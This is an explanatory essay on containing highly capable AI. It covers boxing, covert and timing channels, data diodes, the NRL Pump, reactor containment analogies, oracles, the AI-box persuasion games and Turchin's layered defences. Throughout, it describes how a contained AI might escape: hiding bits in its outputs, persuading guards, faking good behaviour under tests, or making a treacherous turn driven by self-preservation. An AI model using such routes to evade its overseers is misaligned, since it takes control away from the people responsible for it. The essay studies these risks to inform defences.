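# Containment and one-way gates as safety designs for highly capable AI

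## What containment and one-way gates are meant to do

Containment, in AI safety, means limiting an AI system's effects by controlling every path between the system and the rest of the world. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing" and "confinement" as synonyms for it. A one-way gate is a barrier that permits passage in only one direction. Both ideas are older than AI. Reactor buildings hold radioactive material in after an accident, and data diodes are hardware devices that let data flow only one way. Both are attractive for AI safety because they don't depend on what the system is trying to do. A program with no path out of its machine can't do damage outside it, even if its goals are bad or unknown.

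Suppose a laboratory runs an AI that designs proteins. The chemists type in what they need, such as an enzyme that survives high temperatures, and the AI returns an amino acid sequence for them to synthesise. Before they connect the AI to anything, they want to know whether it is pursuing the task they set.

Developers currently have no dependable way to find out how a model will behave. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for hardware that isolates dangerous models, notes that the open Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, too many for anyone to read off what the model will do. Automated methods of interpretation are fragile, and a model's written account of its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. Models can also comply with their developers' norms during training and depart from them afterwards. Testing helps less than one would hope,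 because a capable system may have reasons to cheat. Babcock and colleagues cite the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that almost any final goal gives such a system grounds to preserve itself and acquire resources, and so to falsify the tests that decide its future. The barriers therefore have to be in place before the test for its results to mean much. Babcock and colleagues propose containment as a temporary measure that lets developers build and correct systems that would eventually not need it, since experience with software suggests that nobody will get such a system right at the first attempt.

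### What a container has to control

Most obviously, containment is meant to limit a model's actions. The protein designer might have a robot arm or an account with a synthesis company. An agent, which is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser, has many more ways to affect things. Mickens and colleagues call any channel that brings inputs to a model or takes outputs from it a "port", and they require control of every port the model can see.

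Containment has to control information moving in both directions. Data leaving the system, which security engineers call egress, may include secrets or instructions to someone outside, and the system may learn about its own container from data coming in. The model weights, the numbers learned in training, need particular protection because anyone who has a copy can run the model outside the container, where its controls don't apply.

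Containment is also meant to limit an AI's contact with people and with other systems. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore name two challenges for any box: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading someone to let it out. Mickens and colleagues propose that their containers refuse connections from one another, so that models cannot cooperate to improve themselves.

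Babcock and colleagues note that an air gap, the absence of any network connection, does not protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring, and does not stop a system from altering the hardware it runs on.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there were capable AI systems to contain. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives confidential data to a "service", a program that belongs to somebody else. Operating systems could already keep the service from reading data the customer had not granted it, but they could not stop it from passing the granted data to its owner. The customer might notice a malfunction from the wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit anything to any program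 except its caller. Lampson did not require every program to keep working under these constraints, only that it be unable to leak data.

He sorted the escape routes into three categories.

- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service has to produce, such as its bill. The owner must receive a copy, and the service can encode data in the amount.
- **Storage channels** are anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) keeps that the service can write and an outside program can read. Files are the plain case. A file lock also works: if the system forbids two programs to use a file at once, the service can hold or release the file, and an accomplice who tries to open it learns one bit without reading a word.
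- **Covert channels** are not intended for information at all. The service can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can watch the machine speed up and slow down.

Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and "covert channel" now commonly means a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, single out timing channels, which carry information through the timing of events. Covert channels are hard to remove because they are rarely bugs. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they typically arise from the proper functioning of software in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold.

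Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He judged this "quite impractical", since even reading from a disk or sharing the processor involves the supervisor. A weaker rule lets the program call others if they are themselves confined or if the customer trusts them. The trusted supervisor must then block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

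For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the caller decides what the program sends through them. For a bill, this works like a purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the total, and the service can only accept or refuse. For covert channels, the supervisor would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses until the load on the machine matched what the customer had specified. If this takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit it.

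Masking fails for the protein-designing AI's output, where it matters most, because the chemists cannot work out the design in advance the way a customer can work out a bill. If they could, they would not need the AI. They have to accept an output they did not determine, and they can only limit and inspect it.

### How much a channel carries

Putting a limit on a leak requires a unit of information, such as the bit. A choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a bill that may take any of 1,024 amounts carries ten. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits in separate messages add up. Two such bills allow 1,024 × 1,024 combinations and carry twenty bits. If the receiver knows in advance that some messages are more likely than others, the choice carries less on average. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably,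 per message or per second.

Lampson wrote that restricting the form of a program's bill could reduce the information leaked through it to "a few bits or tens of bits." A program can also leak information by varying the load on the machine. This channel is noisier, but suitable coding will still get a message through slowly, as long as the program has some effect on performance. Even a slow channel can leak a lot if the system runs for long. At one bit a second, it would leak 86,400 bits in a day, or nearly eleven kilobytes, which is several pages of text.

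The protein designer's official output can carry far more information than a bill. There are twenty standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences and can carry up to 100 × log₂ 20, or about 432 bits. The chemists would reject most of those sequences as useless enzymes, but suppose a million designs would satisfy the chemists equally well. The AI's choice among those designs would carry about twenty bits that nobody asked for, and no test of the enzyme would reveal them, because all the designs work.

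A channel's capacity measures how much information can pass through it, not how much harm that information can do. A narrow channel rules out long messages, such as a copy of the weights or a prolonged attempt at persuasion, but a short message can still be dangerous. One bit is enough to approve a shipment, and 432 bits may describe a toxin.

### Capability control and motivation selection

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises how the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified safety methods in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing, or containment, along with incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

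Boxing is containment in the strict sense. Danaher's summary of the chapter, on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) website, divides it into physical and informational boxing. Physical boxing removes devices such as robot arms. It may also add a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because a processor's electrical activity can emit radio signals. Informational boxing restricts what the system may read and say. In the most extreme version, the AI is an oracle, a system restricted to answering questions, that can answer only "yes" or "no".

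Incentive methods place the AI in an environment where cooperating is in its interest. In the version Bostrom develops in most detail, the AI values secret numerical tokens that its operators hand over one at a time. The first token is worth 99 per cent of all the utility the AI could ever have, the next is worth 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on, so the AI would gain almost nothing from a long plan that put the next token at risk. The scheme is weaker if the AI doubts that its operators will keep handing over tokens, because it then has a reason to take precautions against them.

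Stunting means giving an AI slower hardware, less memory or less data. Bostrom saw a dilemma in this, because too much stunting reduces the AI to ordinary software and too little leaves it able to overcome the limits. One of his examples, an AI given only facts about peptide chemistry, is close to the protein designer. He doubted that such a limit would hold, because a sufficiently intelligent AI may be able to infer a good deal about other subjects from a narrow set of data. Tripwires are tests or detectors that trigger a restriction or a shutdown when a set condition is met.

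Motivation selection also has four forms. Direct specification gives the system explicit principles, domesticity gives it goals that confine its interest to a small domain, indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out what is valuable, and augmentation starts from a mind with good motives and makes it more intelligent. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, suggests combining the two classes by pairing domesticity with physical containment, so that the AI is trapped and also has no wish to escape. The line between the classes is not perfectly sharp, and Danaher's summary finds incentive methods hard to tell apart from motivation selection.

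A sandbox is a form of boxing in which a program or agent runs in a restricted computing environment, apart from other systems. It often runs under a hypervisor, which isolates programs in virtual machines and controls their access to devices. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for an environment that also has monitors, means of intervention and a preserved record of events. In Bostrom's terms, that is a box with something like a tripwire inside. The paper's definition includes an entry for residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls.

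Babcock and colleagues looked up the major virtualisation and sandboxing products in a public vulnerability database and found that every one they checked had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They recommend layering different kinds of mechanisms to avoid what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

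*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, also raises a strategic objection to the whole class of methods, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only hold a superintelligence back until a less careful developer's unconstrained system overtakes it. The guide acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or could help to reach a more stable situation.

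### The vessel and the gate

All these designs draw on two engineering images, the sealed vessel and the one-way gate. A sealed vessel is meant to keep everything in, and it is judged by what leaks under the conditions it was built to withstand (its design basis). A one-way gate is meant to let something through, and it is judged by what it passes and whether the reverse path is really closed.

Sealing off a protein-designing AI completely would be the safest way to contain it, but the AI would be worthless because no design could reach the chemists. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that completely isolating any superintelligence would likewise forgo the benefits for which anyone would build it. Letting a chemist read even one sequence creates an opening in the container. Reporting only that a suitable enzyme exists makes the opening smaller but doesn't close it. Every useful container therefore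 has a gate, and the argument for its safety has to cover whatever passes through.

The path back to the AI is easy to overlook. If the chemists synthesise the enzyme, measure how well it works and type the result back in so that the AI can improve the design, the AI can act on the laboratory and observe the effect. The arrangement is then no longer one-way, even if each crossing is harmless by itself.

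### Three senses of "one-way"

**Data flow.** "One-way" most often refers to the direction in which data may move, and the right direction depends on what the barrier protects. Blocking the outward path keeps secrets and weights inside, while blocking the inward path keeps the system ignorant of what lies outside. *Side-channels*, a short post on how the two differ in difficulty, accepts that outward leaks are more or less inevitable but argues that a developer can keep a program from learning particular facts about the outside. The program must have no clock, network or source of randomness, and its training data must be just as likely in a world where those facts were different. This answers part of Bostrom's worry about narrow data, though only where the condition on training data holds. For the protein designer, that condition cannot hold for facts about biochemistry, which the data describes.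 It might hold for facts about human psychology, if the choice of proteins in the data did not itself reflect what people care about.

A container's **security level** can also be designed to move in one direction, toward stricter confinement, like a ratchet. Mickens and colleagues give their container a series of isolation levels, from normal operation through restricted inputs and outputs to a state in which the model cannot use any port. If the hypervisor fails an internal check, it reboots into offline isolation, so that a fault leads to tighter confinement. In the protein laboratory, a monitor might be able to close the outgoing line but not reopen it. An attacker who took control of the monitor could stop the work but could not release anything. However, every false alarm would also stop the work until a person stepped in.

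**Influence over time.** A process can also be closed off from the outside world until it ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI sealed in a room with its operator. The AI acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the operator has given all the rewards for that episode, so power over the outside would gain it nothing. During the episode, data can pass freely both ways between the AI and the operator, which a one-way data gate would forbid. If the protein designer worked under this rule, the chemist would score each design inside the room and take it out afterwards. The AI would have no reason to aim for an effect outside the room, but the protein could still affect the world like any other, so the chemist would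 still have to find out whether it is safe.

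## Reactor buildings and data diodes: where the two images come from

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fragments of split atoms in its fuel continue to decay. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. The containment, a thick steel and concrete building around the reactor, has to keep that material in. Arndt's *Regulatory Aspects of Containment Leakage Testing* describes it as the final barrier between the plant's main source of radioactivity and the outside world. The containment also protects the reactor from outside events such as tornadoes.

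Engineers design the building for a particular set of accidents, called design-basis accidents. For a water-cooled reactor, the most demanding of these is typically a break in a large coolant pipe. The water in the pipe is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under pressure. When the pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and the pressure in the building rises. Sprays and coolers then condense the steam and bring the pressure back down. Engineers calculate the peak pressure and add a margin to get the design pressure, which the building is built to withstand.

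The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires an "essentially leak tight barrier". The word "essentially" is needed because every real building leaks a little. One plant's operating limits, on file with the NRC, allow all the penetrations and isolation valves together to leak no more than 0.125 per cent of the building's air by weight in 24 hours, at 59 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. If the building held 100 tonnes of air, that would be 125 kilograms a day. NRC analysts use the design leakage rate to work out the radiological consequences of a loss of coolant, so the guarantee is a maximum leakage rate that holds up to a stated pressure.

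Most of the engineering effort goes into the openings in the wall for pipes, cables and doors. Isolation valves close the pipes in an accident. Under NRC (2007) guidance, reviewers check how fast these valves close, whether there is a backup, and whether they would survive an earthquake, flying debris or a broken pipe whipping about. Operators test the building as a whole and then the parts separately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines one class of test for seals, air locks and electrical penetrations and another for the valves.

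Even these tests can mislead. Some valves seal more tightly as the pressure on them rises (NRC, 2025, symposium slides), so engineers who test such a valve above the peak accident pressure also have to show that it would not leak more at the lower pressure of a real accident.

The containment is the outermost of several layers. The fuel is a ceramic that retains much of its radioactive material. It is sealed in metal tubes, and a steel vessel and its piping enclose the tubes. Other systems are designed to stop an accident before it reaches the building. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth.

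### Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi

In March 1979, much of the core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, because a valve stuck and the operators misread their instruments. Hot metal in the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned inside the containment building. The pressure spiked to about 28 psi, roughly half of what the building was designed for, and the building held. Some radioactive gas still escaped, mostly through pipes that carried water and gas to a neighbouring building in normal operation.

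The accident at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, went beyond the plant's design basis. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors lost cooling, and their cores melted. Their containments were much smaller than the one at Three Mile Island and relied on a pool of water to condense steam. Without cooling, the pressure inside them rose well past the design value. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings, probably through overstressed seals, and exploded at Units 1 and 3.

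The Unit 4 building exploded too, although its reactor had no fuel in it. Investigators concluded that hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed backwards into Unit 4 through connected exhaust pipes. The operators intended the gas to go up the stack, but nothing in the piping reliably prevented it from going the other way.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails in 10 per cent of accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. Layers are attractive because mediocre barriers can provide very good protection when combined.

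Now suppose that in 1 per cent of accidents a single event, such as a flood, defeats all three barriers at once. In the other 99 per cent they fail independently as before. The total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the earlier figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality would only lower the total to about 1.01 per cent, whereas halving the chance of the common-cause failure would lower it to about 0.6 per cent. The tsunami at Fukushima was a common cause in this sense, since it disabled backups that would have been very unlikely to break down separately on the same afternoon.

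Counting barriers is usually much easier than showing that they are independent. Two sandboxes from different vendors may run on the same processor, and one administrator may hold the passwords to both.

### How a data diode works

A data diode is the simplest one-way gate for information. The sending computer's electrical signal switches a light source on and off, the light crosses a gap, and a detector turns it back into an electrical signal for the receiving computer. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so data cannot travel back. Curt Nilsen built such a device at Sandia, a US national laboratory, while working on monitoring for arms control, according to the lab's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*.

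A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on software rules that an administrator can get wrong or an attacker can change. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, recommends diodes for high-risk sites because misconfiguring one cannot restore two-way traffic.

An organisation can install a diode in either of two orientations.

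Nilsen's diode lets a classified network receive information from outside without releasing any. This protects the network's secrets but does not protect it from harmful data.

In *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, Jones and Bowersox designed a diode that lets election results out for publication and lets nothing in. The results are public anyway, but nobody outside should be able to reach the computer that counts the votes. A dam or power station that reports its readings to the public needs the same protection.

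The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance says that a data diode generally protects the confidentiality of the receiver's data and the integrity and availability of the sender's.

A single diode would not be enough for the protein-designing AI, whichever way it pointed. If it pointed inward, the AI could read the scientific literature but could not deliver a design. If it pointed outward, the AI could deliver designs and nobody could tamper with it through the diode, but the chemists would need another way to tell it what they wanted.

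Jones and Bowersox also wanted election observers with little technical knowledge to be able to check the device. Their prototype has fewer than 20 components and no integrated circuits, and it fits in a mint tin. They had hoped to use a type of light sensor that doesn't look like any light-emitting part, but it was too slow. The physics is certain, but somebody still has to confirm that the right part is in the right place, and this is slightly harder to do by eye because the sensors they settled on come in the same packages as the light sources.

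### Doing without acknowledgements

On an ordinary network link, the receiver acknowledges each message, and the sender resends any that isn't acknowledged. An acknowledgement is data travelling backwards, so a diode blocks it. The sender then can't tell whether a message arrived damaged or whether the receiving computer is switched on. Many common connections don't work through a diode. Jones and Bowersox ruled out USB and Ethernet because both need two-way signalling at a low level, even when the user's data goes only one way.

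They make up for the loss by having the election computer broadcast all the results repeatedly, with a checksum after each record, so a receiver that misses a record can pick it up on the next round. Officials check the receiving side to confirm that the link works. Repeating a short table of votes is easy, but this would be a poor way to move a large database or run a live control system.

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) tried to let the receiver acknowledge messages while limiting what the acknowledgements could leak. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a low-security computer, Low, that sends messages to a high-security computer, High. If High acknowledged these messages directly, a malicious program on High could pass secrets to an accomplice on Low by encoding them in the timing of the replies.

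The NRL Pump sits between a low-security system (Low) and a high-security system (High). Low sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer and acknowledges it. The Pump separately passes the message to High and deletes it once High acknowledges it. Nothing High writes reaches Low.

This leaves a timing channel, which opens when the buffer is full. The Pump then can't accept another message until High takes one out, so High controls how long Low waits for its next acknowledgement. Suppose the shortest possible wait is τ, and the two malicious programs agree that a wait of τ means 0 and a wait of 2τ means 1. Let N(k) be the number of different messages High can send in time k. Each message ends in either a 0 or a 1, so

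N(k) = N(k − τ) + N(k − 2τ).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, so N grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, in every interval τ. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per τ. Allowing more than two waiting times raises it to at most 1 bit per τ. If τ is one millisecond, High could leak up to 1,000 bits a second.

As a remedy, Kang and Moskowitz add a random delay to each acknowledgement, with an average based on High's recent response times. When High is slow, Low's acknowledgements slow down too, so Low sends less and the buffer rarely fills. A malicious High has to stall for a long time to fill it, which raises the running average and slows every later signal. Honest users lose almost nothing, because Low could not usefully have sent faster than High could receive. For a buffer that holds n messages, Kang and Moskowitz put the channel's capacity below 1/n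 of the ordinary link's. With n = 100, the 1,000 bits a second in the example would drop below ten.

Part of this bound rests on informal argument. High could also signal through the running average, without filling the buffer. Kang and Moskowitz say that a full analysis of this strategy would be complicated, but they "feel" that the bound still holds. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010), in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, later modelled the Pump more formally as a communication system with feedback, though only in certain situations.

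Jones and Bowersox reject pumps for elections. A pump is too complex for a lay observer to check, and even one bit sent in the wrong direction could be too much if it meant "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now". The Pump is better suited to protecting long secrets, because it slows down anyone stealing them.

### What a diode does not check

A data diode controls only the direction in which data flows. NCSC warns against treating one as a complete defence when software on the trusted side has to read untrusted data that arrives through it. A malformed file can cross a diode as easily as a good one and then exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. NCSC would expect, at a minimum, hardware to verify the structure of the data first.

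The guidance also calls it an "anti-pattern" to install one diode in each direction with software between them managing the exchange. Each diode works as intended, but together they make a two-way connection. Putting a diode on each path in the protein laboratory would likewise leave its feedback loop intact. In its later *Cross domain approach and architecture*, NCSC says that safe transfer between networks takes more than buying a single appliance.

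Hidden messages can also travel in the permitted direction. Jones and Bowersox point out that a corrupt election computer could leak the cryptographic keys that authenticate its results by hiding them in the spacing of the text or in tiny delays between characters. An accomplice could then use the keys to forge results. They therefore require a rigid format with only one correct way to write each record, and they want auditors to look for unexplained delays in the source code. This works because a table of votes leaves very little room for variation, far less than a protein sequence does.

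Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of harmful content crossing an air gap. It had already reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which were not connected to the internet, and damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It most likely got in on a removable drive that somebody carried into the plant. The plant still needed files from outside, so people had to bring them in. Once inside, Stuxnet could do its damage without further instructions, so blocking outgoing data would not have stopped it.

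Jones and Bowersox describe the same weakness in election offices that carry results out on a thumb drive. Officials think of the drive as moving data outward, but it can carry an infection in when they bring it back for the next batch. Jones and Bowersox consider paper and write-once discs safe because nobody brings those back, but they suspect many offices would find such media so cumbersome that they would cheat.

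### Turchin's reactor model for AI

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applies the reactor's layers to AI in some detail. A reactor keeps its chain reaction at a steady level rather than letting it grow without limit. Turchin thinks the corresponding danger in AI is unlimited self-improvement, in which each gain in capability makes a system better at improving itself. Most of his measures are meant to keep this from starting, and he regards the box itself as a late and weak defence.

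| Level | In a reactor | In Turchin's AI design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical design that limits the reaction by itself | Safe goals and architecture |
| 2 | Neutron detectors and emergency rods | Monitoring for a "treacherous turn", with automatic shutdown |
| 3 | Containment building | Isolation from the internet and the outside world |
| 4 | Exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Attempts to stop an AI that has escaped |

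The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has been cooperating turns against its operators. Turchin argues that there must be a short period between the AI's decision to hide its plans and its first attempt to hide them, when a monitor that could read its thoughts would detect the decision. He concedes that this period could be as short as a millisecond, and that the internal processes of most neural networks are opaque. The argument also assumes that deception begins with an explicit decision. A system that had learned during training to give a misleading account of itself might never make one.

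To illustrate the value of layers, Turchin multiplies four independent 10 per cent failure rates and gets one in ten thousand. But he gives an AI boxing system only "something like 10 per cent" probability of stopping a malevolent AI. Four independent layers that each failed 90 per cent of the time would all fail together about 66 per cent of the time. He gets a better figure, about 4.2 per cent (0.9³⁰), by counting around 30 separate measures with that same 90 per cent failure rate. But many of the 30 are variations on a few ideas, such as ways to switch the computer off, so an AI that could get around one would have a better chance against the next.

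Turchin recognises this problem and cites Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying many small probabilities, which he thinks rests partly on the point that a sufficiently powerful agent will get through every stage. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of beating the first of four layers, but any AI able to beat the first has a 50 per cent chance against each of the others. The chance that it gets through all four is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 per cent, which is 125 times the figure for independent layers. The common cause of failure here is the AI's ability, so no flood or shared component is needed.

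This is why Turchin claims only that layered confinement may hold a roughly human-level AI, not a superintelligence. He suggests a safe operating level at which an AI is useful but can't break out, and guesses that it is about the ability of ten people working together. He expects an AI above the level of about a thousand people to break most of the defences. He calls the figure of ten "rather intuitive", and the paper contains no measurements to support either number.

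Turchin also wants to limit how often anyone uses such a system. If each question to an AI carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is about 90 per cent, and for 10,000 questions it is about 37 per cent. A laboratory might keep to such a limit for a few very important problems, but a company selling model access to millions of people could not. He expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years.

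### Steam does not look for the weakest weld

Steam under pressure pushes on the whole wall of a reactor building according to laws that engineers know. It will escape through the weakest weld, but it can't search for that weld or wait until an inspector has left. A leak test therefore shows a good deal about how the building will behave in an accident at the same pressure. A capable AI, however, might behave well in a test because it is being tested. An AI also has no equivalent of a design pressure. Engineers can calculate how much energy a broken pipe will release, but nobody can yet calculate the most that a given model could do to get out.

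The idea of an acceptable leak rate also applies poorly to AI. A small leak of radioactive gas does roughly proportionate harm, and the gas disperses and decays. Information can be copied, so a single leak of a model's weights may be as bad as a hundred. Turchin notes a similar difference at his fourth level, in that contamination fades with distance and time but an escaped AI would grow as it gained resources.

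The reactor practice of listing every opening, giving each one a valve, and testing the valves separately does carry over to AI containment. Guillotine, the hardware container for dangerous models, also uses physical fail-safes borrowed from nuclear plants, such as disconnecting the cables, which software cannot reverse.

The data diode is the better analogy because its guarantee does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI on the receiving side could be far more intelligent than the people who built it and still be unable to send data back through the diode, because the photodetector on that side does not emit light. But the guarantee covers only one path in one direction. The AI might still find another path that the builders had missed, or produce something that a person would willingly carry out of the room.

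## An AI that may only answer questions

The simplest way to get some use out of a contained AI is to let out only its answers, through a single channel. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied such AIs, called oracles, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

The design combines four restrictions. The operators keep the computer in a sealed place with no network connection or attached machinery. They restrict its output, usually to text. People read each answer and decide what to do about it. Between questions, the operators reset the program to an earlier saved state, so it can't remember its earlier answers or carry a plan from one question to the next.

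The protein-designing AI is already nearly an oracle. To become one, it would have to lose its robot arm and its account with the synthesis company, and start every request from the same saved state. The chemists could tell it how well the last enzyme worked only by writing the result into the next question.

The people who read the answers are still at risk. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle among the dangers. Dependence can develop without any deceit. A finance ministry that had followed an oracle's advice for ten years, with good results, would find it hard to reject the advice in the eleventh. Resets don't help much with this, because they erase only the program's memory.

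The same paper nevertheless calls an oracle strictly safer than a general AI. An unrestricted version of the same system could do anything the oracle could do by talking, and more. But this argument compares two versions of one AI. The restriction does not make anyone safer if it leads a laboratory to run a system it would otherwise have thought too dangerous to build. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom for the view that isolation guarantees little if the AI's goals conflict with those of its users.

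### The AI-box games

Nobody can directly test whether a superintelligent AI could talk its way out of a box, so in 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tried a role-play. One player takes the part of the AI and the other is the "Gatekeeper", and they talk by text for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours. The AI wins if the Gatekeeper knowingly decides to let it out. Tricking the Gatekeeper doesn't count, and the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The Gatekeeper wins if the AI is still in the box when the time is up, and must keep talking until then. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

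By his own account, Yudkowsky won his first two games as the AI. He then played three more for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. Other people have since played with mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports on one game as the Gatekeeper and one as the AI. The Gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* let the AI out, while the AI player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* failed to get out.

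In these games, some people who expected to hold out did not, even against a human opponent. The games are very little evidence of how often this would happen. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. The players were volunteers from a small online community, and those with a surprising result had more reason to write about it. Without the logs, nobody else can judge whether a Gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or to something that only made sense in a game. Participants in later discussions recall that Yudkowsky kept the logs secret because he thought readers who saw one strategy would conclude that they could have stopped that one.

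The game is also both easier and harder for the guard than real life would be. A real guard would face a more capable AI for far longer than two hours. But a real guard could also think about a plausible argument overnight and ask other people about it, as one commenter on the losing AI player's account proposes. Another commenter would reply to everything by granting that it might be true and refusing anyway. That would probably win the game, but it would not work for an oracle, because the chemists have no reason to ask questions unless they can act on some of the answers.

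### Measured persuasion

The evidence about persuasion by text is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with the change in a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

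| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

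The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is encouraging for designers of oracles because it means that limiting output reduces persuasion. But the limit only reduced the AI to the level of the best people in the study, who still moved opinions by almost ten points.

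The results are less encouraging about whether human readers can filter out false claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

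None of the participants was guarding anything or knew whether their partner was an AI. Changing someone's view of a policy, or getting 21 pence from them, is very different from persuading a trained employee to break a rule. But it is little reassurance that the effect faded, because a guard has to give in only once.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

One response is to stop talking to the AI and only watch it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world designed so that nothing the AI did there could affect ours. Researchers would observe it, for many simulated generations if necessary, and release it only if it proved benign.

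Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof world of this kind is impossible, or at least pointless. We have to at least observe the AI to get any use out of it, and once we do, information has left the simulation and influenced us. The people watching are also the people who can release it. If the AI knows about them and can communicate with them, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure if they released it. Even without communicating directly, an AI that has read human books could work out what its observers hope to see and behave accordingly.

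To prevent this, the builders would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. Chalmers thought they could never do so completely, because the simulated world would contain clues about its designers. He considered confinement almost certainly hopeless for a system far beyond human intelligence. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, because he thought they were safer than giving an AI a body and would probably give people at least some time to observe it.

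The argument against perfect isolation is convincing, but a leak of some information does not necessarily mean that the AI can escape. Observers could learn a single fact about a simulation without that fact being able to persuade them of anything. The risk of escape depends greatly on how much information gets out and what the observers do with it.

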